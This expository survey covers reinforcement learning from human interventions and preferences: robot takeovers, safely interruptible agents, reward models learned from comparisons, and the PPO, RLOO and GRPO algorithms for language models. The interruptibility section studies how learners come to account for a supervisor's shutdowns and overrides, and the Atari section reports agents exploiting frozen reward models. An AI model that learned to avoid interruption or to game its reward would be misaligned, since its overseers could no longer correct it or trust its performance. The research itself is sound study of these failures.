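Each success rate comes from 100 trials. Across all tasks, the robots trained by reinforcement learning were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds compared with 9.6 for those trained by imitation. Reinforcement learning favours speed because it discounts later rewards, while imitation does not train the robot to work faster than its operator.

Takeovers mattered most on tasks where the robot was unlikely to succeed by chance. When it trained with 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled the dashboard. It still learned to flip an object in a pan every time, but nobody had used takeovers for that task.

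Operators can also help too much. Luo and colleagues warn that long takeovers ending in success make the critic overestimate values, especially early in training. This is probably because the data then include good outcomes from states where the robot would still fail on its own. They recommend that operators make brief, specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

### Corrections for large robot models

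Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trains one with a method called RECAP. Policy gradients suit this model badly because the way it generates movements makes the probability of an action hard to compute. Methods such as PPO also need fresh data from the current policy, whereas RECAP has to use demonstrations, corrections and old attempts together.

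RECAP therefore gives the model the advantage as an input. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. If it predicts 100 remaining steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 30, the robot is 20 steps ahead of the prediction, so the advantage is +20. The system labels each action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task. The model learns by supervised training to produce the actions that go with each label, so it can also learn from bad attempts, which provide examples for the negative label. When deployed, it always receives the positive label.

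Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they acknowledge that even experts are inconsistent and can't improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. In their view, corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot explore.

Adding practice data with this method more than doubled successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the corrections. In a simpler laundry task, two rounds of practice without corrections raised successes per hour by 50%.

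Amin and colleagues also trained the model on the same laundry data with a version of PPO. They had to restrict PPO's updates tightly to keep training stable, and it did far worse than RECAP. This result supports their concern about policy gradients on old data, but the comparison covers only one task and one adaptation of PPO.

Two systems from 2026 make more use of the movement the robot had planned. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how a person would correct a proposed movement and how consistent the correction would be in each dimension. The policy then maximises a critic's Q-value while staying close to the predicted correction. Each squared deviation from that correction is divided by the variance of people's corrections in that dimension, so the policy has more freedom to seek a higher Q-value where corrections vary more. If corrections to the gripper's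 height have a standard deviation of 1 mm and sideways corrections have one of 10 mm, a deviation of 5 mm counts as 25 in height but only 0.25 sideways.

BEE averaged a 91.2% success rate across three real tasks and one simulated task. *RL Token* (2026), a method that stores the person's correction in place of the robot's proposal, reached 57.5% with the same amount of data. *RL Token* reached 96.7% on one task with about three times as much data, so part of BEE's advantage is faster learning.

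*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) presents a method that lets an operator inspect a robot's upcoming motion and intervene before the robot makes a mistake. The policy learns to prefer the operator's motion to the one it had planned from the same position, so it learns from the overridden action without estimating Q-values.

### What repeated interruption teaches

A person may also interrupt an agent for reasons unrelated to the task. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts down the robot and brings it in. The designer still wants the robot to fetch boxes, but the interruptions make fetching look worse than sorting.

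Suppose each run consists of one job, the walk outside earns nothing, and γ = 0.9. Q-learning's target for going outside uses the best next action, carrying a box, so it values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Sarsa's target uses the action the robot takes next, which is "shut down" half the time. Sarsa therefore values going outside at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort.

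Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property in a finite task, provided it keeps exploring. Interruptions can become more and more frequent, but the agent must sometimes act without being interrupted. For example, on the nth visit to a state, it could explore with probability c/√n and escape interruption with probability c′/√n. The probability of doing both is proportional to 1/n, and the sum of these probabilities is infinite, so every action still happens infinitely often.

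Ordinary Sarsa lacks the property, but a small change provides it. When someone interrupts the agent, the update uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed action.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the Q-learning result to almost any kind of intervention. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one element to the standard model, the probability P(a|π,s) that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. They proved that, under the same exploration condition, Q-learning with a table converges to the Q-values of the original task, and so to the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. This happens because P does not appear in the equation that Q-learning solves.

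How an interruption affects Q-learning depends on which action the agent records. If the robot logs "shut down" as its action, the interruption does not affect what it learns. If it logs "carry a box" and then ends up back inside without one, the interruption appears to be part of the environment, and the robot learns to account for it like any other obstacle.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributes Q-learning's indifference to interventions to its being off-policy, and describes Sarsa and policy gradients as needing modification to be safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt showed that whether an algorithm is off-policy doesn't always determine whether it ignores interventions. Virtual Sarsa, as they call it, is on-policy but ignores interventions because its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that was carried out, so it takes later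 interventions into account but not one in the current step. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by the total reward they earn, which interventions affect, so they take all interventions into account.

### Where REINFORCE falls

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy gradient methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tried one such method, REINFORCE, in a single artificial one-step task, where it behaved differently from every other algorithm tested. They left a precise account of its behavior to later work. The following analysis is based on the update rule and has not been tested experimentally.

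Suppose the cart in square 3 is equally likely to move left or right. It chooses left, but the trainer overrides that choice and moves the cart right, into the dock, for a reward of +1. With a learning rate of 0.2, updating on the chosen action raises the probability of moving left from 0.50 to 0.55, while updating on the executed action raises the probability of moving right by the same amount.

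The version that uses the chosen action treats the trainer as part of the environment. The trainer's response to each chosen action doesn't depend on the policy's parameters θ, so it drops out of the gradient like the environment's other probabilities. REINFORCE therefore maximises the return the agent gets with the trainer present. If the trainer always rescues the cart, both choices in square 3 earn +1, and on average the cart learns no preference between them. The argument fails if the trainer responds to the policy's probabilities as well as to the chosen action, because the response then depends on θ.

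The version that uses the executed action copies the trainer in proportion to the return. Its update generally isn't the gradient of any expected return, and subtracting a baseline changes the average update, because the proof that a baseline is harmless requires the actions to come from the policy. Its updates also reflect later interruptions. In the warehouse, the return after going outside still averages 0.45, so the robot learns to stay inside.

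Importance weights would remove this effect. If the robot's policy is to always carry a box when outside, but the person allows this only half the time, carrying gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and shutting down gets 0. The weighted return is 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, the same as Q-learning's estimate.

| Algorithm | What it learns from | Takes interventions into account? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best next action | No |
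| Virtual Sarsa | Next action drawn from its own policy | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Next action carried out | Later ones only |
| Evolution strategies | Total reward of each policy | Yes |
| REINFORCE, chosen action | Return that followed | Yes, by analysis |
| REINFORCE, executed action | Return that followed | Later ones; copies the current one, by analysis |
| REINFORCE, executed action with importance weights | Reweighted return | No, by analysis |

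### The cost of ignoring interventions

An agent that ignores interventions also ignores the loss of control over its own actions. Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small grid where the agent could pick up a bottle of whisky on the way to its goal. The whisky brought a small reward, but afterwards 90% of the agent's actions were random and mostly led away from the goal. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink it because their targets were computed as if they would still choose their own actions. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to avoid it. In a second grid, where a supervisor could interrupt the agent, the two pairs of algorithms again behaved differently, but this time Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which ignored the interruptions, behaved as the designers wanted.

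A designer can get both results by logging a supervisor's override as the agent's action and damage as something that happened to the agent. The designer has to know in advance which kind of event each one is.

Ignoring interventions can also reduce reward. In another test, Q-learning kept choosing an action that a supervisor overrode, and earned close to −3 per run when an acceptable policy would have earned about 2. Langlois and Everitt still consider this behavior arguably preferable to that of an agent that adapts, because the supervisor can see from the repeated attempts that something is wrong with the reward.

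These proofs apply only to agents that store their Q-values in a table, and robots with neural networks share only some of those agents' relevant features. HIL-SERL's critic uses a next action drawn from the robot's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does, which should favour behaviour that works without an operator. The trained robots worked alone, but the experiments didn't test whether they had learned to ignore interruptions. RECAP's value function learns from how whole attempts turned out, including those an expert rescued, so it may underestimate how serious a mistake would be without the expert.

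The requirement that every action be tried infinitely often is also hard to meet outside a simulation. A careful supervisor never lets a robot carry out a dangerous action, so Q-learning never observes the result. If the values are stored in a table, the estimate for that action stays at its starting value. A neural network estimates it from similar actions, and may rate the dangerous action highly if those worked well. Proxy value propagation assigns a value of −1 to the action the supervisor overrode, so it can learn from the intervention without the robot having to carry out the action.

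## Learning a reward model from comparisons

Live scores and takeovers both require a person to watch the agent throughout training. This is practical for a robot that learns in an hour or two, but an agent may need thousands of hours of practice to learn a video game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their judgements and supplied the reward in their place.

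The raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also call the clips equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers discarded the pairs that raters couldn't compare. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. A rater who gives scores has to keep the same scale in mind for hours. In simulated robot tasks, comparisons also worked much better as training data than exact scores from a program, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. In Atari games, neither was consistently better.

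### From choices to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model turns choices into numbers. It assumes that each clip has a total reward R, and that a person picks a clip with a probability proportional to exp(R). For two clips, this gives

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

where 1 ≻ 2 means that the person prefers clip 1. Each R is the sum of the rewards that the model predicts for the steps in that clip. If the sums are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

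Training adjusts the reward model to give higher probability to the choices people made. The loss for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the clip the rater chose. In the example, the model gives the first clip a probability of 0.73, so the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose that clip and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. The gradient pushes R₁ up and R₂ down in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 if the rater chose the first clip, and pushes them the other way in proportion to 0.73 if the rater chose the second, so choices that the model gave a low probability change it more.

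The loss depends only on the sum of the predicted rewards in a clip, so its gradient is the same for each step's predicted reward. One comparison therefore can't show which moment made the clip better, and the model has to learn that from many clips that partly overlap. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so that one careless answer about an obvious pair wouldn't distort the model too much.

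### Training the agent and the reward model together

In the 2017 system, the agent learned from the reward model's predictions while raters compared clips of the agent's recent behaviour and the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because they expected them to cope better with a reward that changed during training. They trained the game agents with A2C, an actor-critic method, and the robots with TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy.

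With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents that received the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned substantially in most of the seven Atari games tested, but never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*. In the racing game *Enduro*, raters favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their comparisons did better than one trained on the game's own score. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, for which no one had written a reward function, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. The results with human raters came from a single run per task, so small differences mean little.

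Raters had to keep comparing the agent's behavior throughout training. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start, agents in *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up extremely long rallies. An untrained agent rarely produces a long rally, so early comparisons provide little information about whether one is good. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the reward model was not trained on.

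### Stale rewards and relabelling

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) paired the same kind of reward model with a deep Q-network. Q-learning is off-policy, so the agent could store a million steps and learn from each one repeatedly. But if the reward model keeps changing, the rewards stored with those steps soon become outdated.

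Suppose an early reward model gives the cart +0.5 for moving left from square 2, and a later one gives −0.5. If the cart stored the +0.5 with that move, it will keep learning that the move is good. Ibarz and colleagues avoided this by storing steps without rewards and computing the reward with the current reward model each time the agent reused a step.

This corrects the data but not the Q-values the agent has already learned. With γ = 0 and α = 0.2, an estimate of 0.5 falls to 0.3, 0.14, 0.01 and then −0.09, so the cart has to replay the move four times before the estimate turns negative. With a higher γ, the old reward has also raised the estimates for moves that lead to square 2, and these take longer to correct.

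Plain REINFORCE doesn't store old steps or values, so after the reward model changes, its next update uses only new rewards. Its policy still reflects the old rewards, though, until further updates change it. Actor-critic methods such as A2C also discard old steps, but their critics still contain values based on old rewards.

The two kinds of learner had different strengths in Atari. Ibarz and colleagues compared their scores with those from the 2017 study, in both cases without demonstrations:

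| Game | Deep Q-network, 6,800 comparisons | Policy gradient, 5,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| *Beamrider* | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| *Breakout* | 100 | 20 |
| *Enduro* | 1,600 | 0 |
| *Pong* | 19 | 20 |
| *Q\*bert* | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| *Seaquest* | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Some of these differences are not due to human feedback. For example, *Enduro* is hard for this type of policy gradient agent even when it trains on the game's own score, because the agent rarely overtakes another car by chance. The table shows that a Q-learner can work with a changing reward model.

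*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) applied the same idea to simulated robots, using the off-policy method soft actor-critic. Whenever the reward model changed, the system relabelled every stored step with a new reward. Before the system asked for any comparisons, the agent practised reaching as many different states as possible so that raters would see varied behaviour instead of random twitching.

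In three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, using 1,400 comparisons from a program that knew that reward. A version of the 2017 method that used PPO didn't match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. The early practice explains part of this gap, since adding it to the PPO version helped in two of the three tasks. Relabelling alone also made a large difference in a separate test with a four-legged robot.

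When a system has a reward model, the main drawback of on-policy learning is the practice time it needs. The agent has to produce new behaviour after every update, but the reward model can score that behaviour without a person, and the raters' earlier comparisons remain useful. Practice takes much longer on a real robot than in a fast simulator. Lee and colleagues argue that slow learning also increases the demand for human feedback. Relabelling old behaviour requires a model that can score it again, whereas Deep COACH could reuse only the trainer's original button presses.

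Continuing to collect human feedback during training also prevented the agents from exploiting the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on frozen reward models from successful runs. In three games, *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse than the original ones because they found behaviour that the model rated highly but that lowered the game score. During normal training, raters would have seen this behaviour in the clips and marked it down, and the researchers found no lasting reward hacking there.

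New comparisons didn't help when the raters wanted something different from what the game rewarded. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. This behavior resembles the positive circuits that trainers created with button presses. Comparisons made feedback easier to give, but the agent still added up approval that people had meant for single moments.

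### What comparisons leave undetermined

Suppose the cart loses 1 point for every move, so it should reach the dock quickly. If we add 2 to every reward, the cart gains 1 point per move instead, and the best policy is never to reach the dock. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, both reward functions predict exactly the same choices between clips of equal length, because the extra points cancel out in R₁ − R₂. No number of such comparisons can therefore distinguish the two functions.

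Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that a constant added to every reward matters only if runs can differ in length. Both Atari studies hid the ends of games from the agent, which turned play into one continuous run. Christiano and colleagues did this because an ending can give away information about the task, but hiding the endings also made the constant harmless.

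Comparisons can also leave the size of rewards unclear. As Ibarz and colleagues note, a rater who prefers a reward of 11 to one of 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 to 10. With the Bradley–Terry model, the estimated difference in reward depends on how often raters disagree or make mistakes. If they choose one clip over another 73% of the time, the difference is 1, and if they choose it 88% of the time, the difference is 2. If they always choose it, the difference could be any large number.

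Whether a risk is worth taking depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risky action is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who judges only outcomes, and never makes a mistake, will prefer winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing in both cases, so a reward model can't learn from these comparisons which action is better.

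Finally, if each clip contains only one step, the comparisons can't be used to infer the discount factor γ, because no later reward is included. The designer then has to choose it.

### Preferences as a measure of regret

We have assumed so far that people prefer the clip with more reward, but Knox and colleagues argue that they prefer the clip with better decisions. Suppose the cart loses 1 point per move, with γ = 1 and the storeroom door shut. In one clip it moves right from square 1 to square 3, and in another it moves left from square 3 to square 1. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. Most people would surely prefer the clip where the cart approaches the dock.

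The regret model captures this. The regret of a clip is how much return its actions gave up compared with the best policy:

regret = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ,aₜ)] = −Σₜ A\*(sₜ,aₜ)

Here V\*, Q\* and A\* are the state value, Q-value and advantage under the best policy. The probability of preferring clip 1 is then

P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂))

Moving right is always the best action, so the first clip has a regret of 0. Each move left wastes two moves, the move itself and the one needed to undo it, so the second clip has a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

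Knox and colleagues proved that a learner with unlimited comparisons generated by this model could recover the best policy, even without knowing the constant or the discount factor. This works because adding a constant to the reward can change which actions are best, and therefore their regret.

To find out how people choose, the researchers taught participants on Mechanical Turk a delivery game in which a van had to cross a 10 by 10 grid without hitting a sheep. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss (lower is better) was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for the model based on reward and 0.57 for the regret model. Even among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward, the values of the clips' start and end states influenced people's choices.

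The regret model also produced good policies from fewer comparisons, although both models did well with enough data. However, the participants had practised the game and learned the exact reward for everything in it. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise good decisions, which is a stronger assumption when they are judging an unfamiliar task.

Like COACH, the regret model treats feedback as an advantage, but it compares behaviour with the best policy rather than the agent's current one. The virtual-dog experiment partly supports each model. The regret model explains why people punished the consistently alright dog for its detour. It doesn't explain why they rewarded the same detour when it followed bad behaviour, because a detour's advantage under the best policy is never positive.

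### Adding up a learned advantage

If preferences reflect regret, the usual method learns an advantage and then treats it as a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, found that this does surprisingly little harm if the advantage is exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the agent maximizes its total by always taking the best action, whatever the discount factor. Treating the advantage as a reward can also speed up learning, because an advantage includes a potential-based bonus. In their tests, Q-learning learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward.

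The trouble starts when the learned advantage contains errors, because comparisons don't fix the constant. In the corridor, moving right has an advantage of 0, and moving left from square 2 or 3 has one of −2. Suppose the model learned values that are all 1.5 too high:

| Move | True advantage | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Right, from any square | 0 | +1.5 |
| Left, from square 2 or 3 | −2 | −0.5 |
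| One round trip between squares 2 and 3 | −2 | +1 |

An agent that adds up the learned values gains 1 point for every round trip, so at γ = 1 it never docks. If the values were too low, every move would reduce its total, and the agent would try to end the run as soon as possible, even by failing. An agent that picks the action with the highest learned value moves right in every square and reaches the dock. TAMER also chooses actions this way, but it learns the values from button presses rather than comparisons.

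Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the learned function in 1,080 runs on small grid tasks with simulated preferences. The results differed in only 75, and in 73 of those the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive total and whether the best policy finished the task.

One partial remedy is to let clips continue after a run ends, with a reward of 0 for every further step. A clip in which the cart docks and rests can then serve as a reference point for clips in which it keeps moving. In the experiments, this brought the value of the best action in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

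Developers usually train chatbots by treating each answer as a separate task, which amounts to setting γ = 0 even though the conversation continues. By the same reasoning, this is the right choice if the reward model has learned an advantage, but it is hard to defend if the model predicts reward.

### Learning the policy without a reward model

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, went further and removed the reward model altogether. They used a version of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. If α is the weight of this bonus, the best policy satisfies

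A\*(s,a) = α log π\*(a|s)

A policy therefore already contains an advantage for every action. Putting this into the regret model gives the probability of a choice in terms of the policy alone:

P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(L₂ − L₁)), where L = Σₜ γᵗ α log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Suppose α and γ are both 1, each clip has two steps, and the policy gives probability 0.8 to each action in the first clip and 0.4 to each in the second. Multiplying the probabilities within each clip gives 0.64 and 0.16, so the predicted preference for the first clip is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 80%. Training adjusts the policy until the predicted preferences match people's choices. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1 in every state, so training can't raise them all by a constant, and the problem from the corridor disappears.

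When a rater prefers clip 1, and γ = 1, the update is

θ ← θ + ηα(1 − P)[Σ ∇ log π(clip 1) − Σ ∇ log π(clip 2)]

where η is the learning rate and the sums run over the actions in each clip. This looks like REINFORCE with a positive return for the chosen clip and a negative one for the other. But REINFORCE needs behaviour from the current policy, while this method can learn from any recorded clips. It also has no Q-values that could become stale.

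Hejna and colleagues tested the contrastive method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. They mainly compared it with learning a reward model and then using implicit Q-learning, which learns from recorded data. When the agents received object positions directly and each clip appeared in one comparison, the contrastive method did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images, the two performed about equally on most tasks, but the contrastive method trained 1.6 times faster and used less than a quarter of the parameters. PPO wasn't consistently better, although it collected 3.84 million additional steps.

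These tests favoured the method because a program had generated the preferences from regret. Results were mixed on datasets with 100 or 500 real human comparisons each. The contrastive method scored 109 and implicit Q-learning 89 on one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, but they scored 48 and 72 on one for a walking robot. Hejna and colleagues think the walking preferences may not reflect regret, because a single person chose them using rules set in advance.

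With limited data, a policy can also match every comparison and still favour actions that appear in none of the clips. The researchers reduced this risk by giving the rejected clip less weight, which favours actions found in the data. They left collecting new comparisons during training for later work. Direct preference optimization, a method for language models, is a special case of their method in which both clips have one step and start from the same state.

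### Keeping the reward model current with few labels

There is only weak evidence that asking people about the most informative examples helps when they have to keep judging new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues selected pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and performance on some tasks got worse. Ibarz and colleagues saw no improvement over random selection. In PEBBLE, selecting uncertain pairs helped with a four-legged robot but not with simpler ones.

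Another option is to get more information from each judgement. Pref-GUIDE did this in 2025 by turning a trainer's live scores into many comparisons. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used written comments. They trained the language models Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Each model was also the starting point for its own reward model. A stronger language model stood in for a human expert, writing a detailed assessment of each sampled text before scoring it.

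The agent trained against the reward model with a policy gradient method. At intervals, the expert assessed fresh texts from the current policy, and the researchers updated the reward model, either by rewriting its instructions or by training it to reproduce the expert's assessments. They measured how much of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments, each method achieved:

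| Reward model | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated with new grading instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Trained on written assessments | 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

The comments mattered more than the scores. A reward model trained only on scores stopped being useful within 200 training steps of each update, even when it had as much data as the best version. One trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both. Comments explain what makes a text good, which probably helps the reward model judge texts unlike those in its training data. As before, choosing which texts the expert should assess made no difference.

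Ye and Benton also give a simple argument for why feedback has to be fresh. For a small policy gradient step of size η, the true reward changes by approximately

ΔJ ≈ η E[R · Â]

where R is the expert's score, Â is the advantage according to the reward model, and the average runs over the current policy's outputs. Training helps as long as the two are positively correlated on what the agent produces now, and a high correlation on last week's outputs guarantees nothing. In the experiments, the correlation fell during training. The approximation isn't fully reliable, because the expert's score sometimes fell even while the correlation was still positive.

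The savings might be smaller with human experts. A language model can write thousands of long assessments in the same style, while people get tired, write less and disagree with one another. The study also covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

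## Training language models on human preferences

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It first learns to predict text and then, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning, to imitate good answers. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, often using a reward model that has learned from raters' comparisons to predict which answers they prefer. The model already writes fluently when reinforcement learning begins, whereas most of the robots and game agents in earlier sections started with little ability to do their tasks.

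### One action per token or one per answer

Text generation fits the framework of states and actions in two ways. Each token can be an action, in which case the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Or the whole answer can be a single action. *SeeUPO* (2026) explains that one question and its answer then form a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent sees a situation, acts once and collects a reward. A conversation is a sequence of such actions, and the user's replies become part of the next state.

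Suppose a reward model gives a 500-token answer a reward of 0.8. An algorithm that treats the whole answer as one action credits the answer as a whole, while one that treats each token as an action could in principle learn which tokens helped, but has only that single reward to learn from. *Stratagem* (2026) points out this difficulty and adds that a meaningful step of reasoning usually takes many tokens.

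Without a critic, the choice makes no difference when γ = 1. If x is the prompt and y the answer, then

log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

so a REINFORCE update that gives every token the same return is identical to one that treats the answer as a single action. If the model makes a mistake halfway through and then corrects it, a high reward reinforces the mistake too, just as REINFORCE would reinforce the cart's step back in the corridor. The updates differ only if a critic or a more detailed reward gives different tokens different values.

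### Reward minus a penalty for change

Training usually aims to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log (π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Here r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and both averages are taken over answers from the policy π. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) describes the reference model π_ref as the model immediately after supervised fine-tuning.

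If β = 0.1 and training has made an answer with a reward of 1 eight times as probable as under the reference model, the penalty is 0.1 × log 8 ≈ 0.21, which leaves a net reward of 0.79. The penalty keeps the model's text similar to what it produced before this training, which also limits over-optimisation of the reward model. Because the log ratio is a sum over tokens, an algorithm can apply the penalty token by token.

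### PPO, leave-one-out REINFORCE and GRPO

PPO, the actor-critic method mentioned in the first section, samples answers from the current model, scores them and takes several update steps on the same batch. To keep these steps from changing the policy too much, it maximises

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â), where ρ = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

π_old is the policy that wrote the answers, and Â is the estimated advantage of a token. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and an original probability of 0.10 stops gaining once its probability reaches 0.12. If its advantage is negative, the push stops at 0.08.

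The advantages come from a critic that estimates V after every token. With γ = 1, PPO computes

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The setting λ, from 0 to 1, determines how far the algorithm trusts the critic. Suppose a model makes a mistake in a maths problem, corrects it, and finishes with a reward of 1. The critic's value starts at 0.5, falls to 0.2 after the mistake and rises to 0.9 after the correction. Ignoring the KL penalty, the advantages are:

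| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Correction | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Final answer | +0.1 | +0.1 |

With λ = 0, PPO discourages the mistake, but only because the critic's value estimate drops after it. With λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline for the final reward, and PPO reinforces the mistake.

A critic is usually another large network, and *RSPO* (2026) cites the computation it requires as the reason newer methods work without one. Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) samples several answers to the same prompt and sets each answer's baseline to the average reward of the others. If four answers have rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the best one has a baseline of 0.67 and an advantage of +1.33. The two middle answers have an advantage of 0, and the worst has −1.33. The baseline doesn't depend on the answer it applies to, so it leaves the average gradient unchanged.

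Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also samples a group of answers, but it subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the rewards were 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0, GRPO would compute the same advantages, but leave-one-out REINFORCE would compute only +0.013, 0, 0 and −0.013. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage and keeps PPO's clipping. It usually subtracts the KL penalty separately, after computing the advantages.

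| Method | Answers per prompt | Advantage | Learned critic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | One is enough | Critic's errors, summed over later tokens | Yes |
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE | Several | Reward minus the average of the other answers | No |
| GRPO | Several | Reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation | No |

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which leave-one-out REINFORCE consistently outperformed PPO at aligning language models. ReMax, a similar method, scores one extra answer and uses its reward as the baseline. According to the survey, ReMax matched PPO's performance with half the memory.

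### Why policy gradients became standard

The number of possible answers is a more serious obstacle to Q-learning in language models than the size of the vocabulary, because no algorithm can score every possible answer to find the best. A language model already computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary each time it writes one. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) uses a sum over the whole vocabulary in its version of Q-learning and describes it as tractable. Textbooks, however, often attribute the rarity of Q-learning in language models to vocabulary size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, calls it intractable to find the highest Q-value among 32,000 to 128,000 tokens at every position.

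The starting point matters more, because a fine-tuned language model is already a good policy that a policy gradient can improve directly, but its logits are not Q-values. Adding 4 to every logit in a state does not change the model's behaviour, whereas adding 4 to every Q-value would mean that the expected return from that state is 4 higher. An algorithm that treats the logits as Q-values therefore starts with arbitrary errors.

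A good starting policy also produces some answers that are good enough to reinforce. In one experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model had a 0% chance of producing the target text before reinforcement learning and never produced it during training. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that in the worst case, any algorithm that learns from rewards for whole answers, not just policy gradients, may need exponentially many answers to improve much on its starting model.

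Finally, the reward usually comes at the end of the answer. One-step Q-learning moves it back one token per update, as it did one square at a time in the corridor, so the reward doesn't affect the value estimate for the first token of a 500-token answer until the 500th update. REINFORCE uses the reward to adjust the probabilities of all 500 tokens at once, though it doesn't separate the tokens that earned the reward from the rest.

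Habit may also play a part. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes that developers have typically optimised their training software for REINFORCE-style methods, so it may not support others well.

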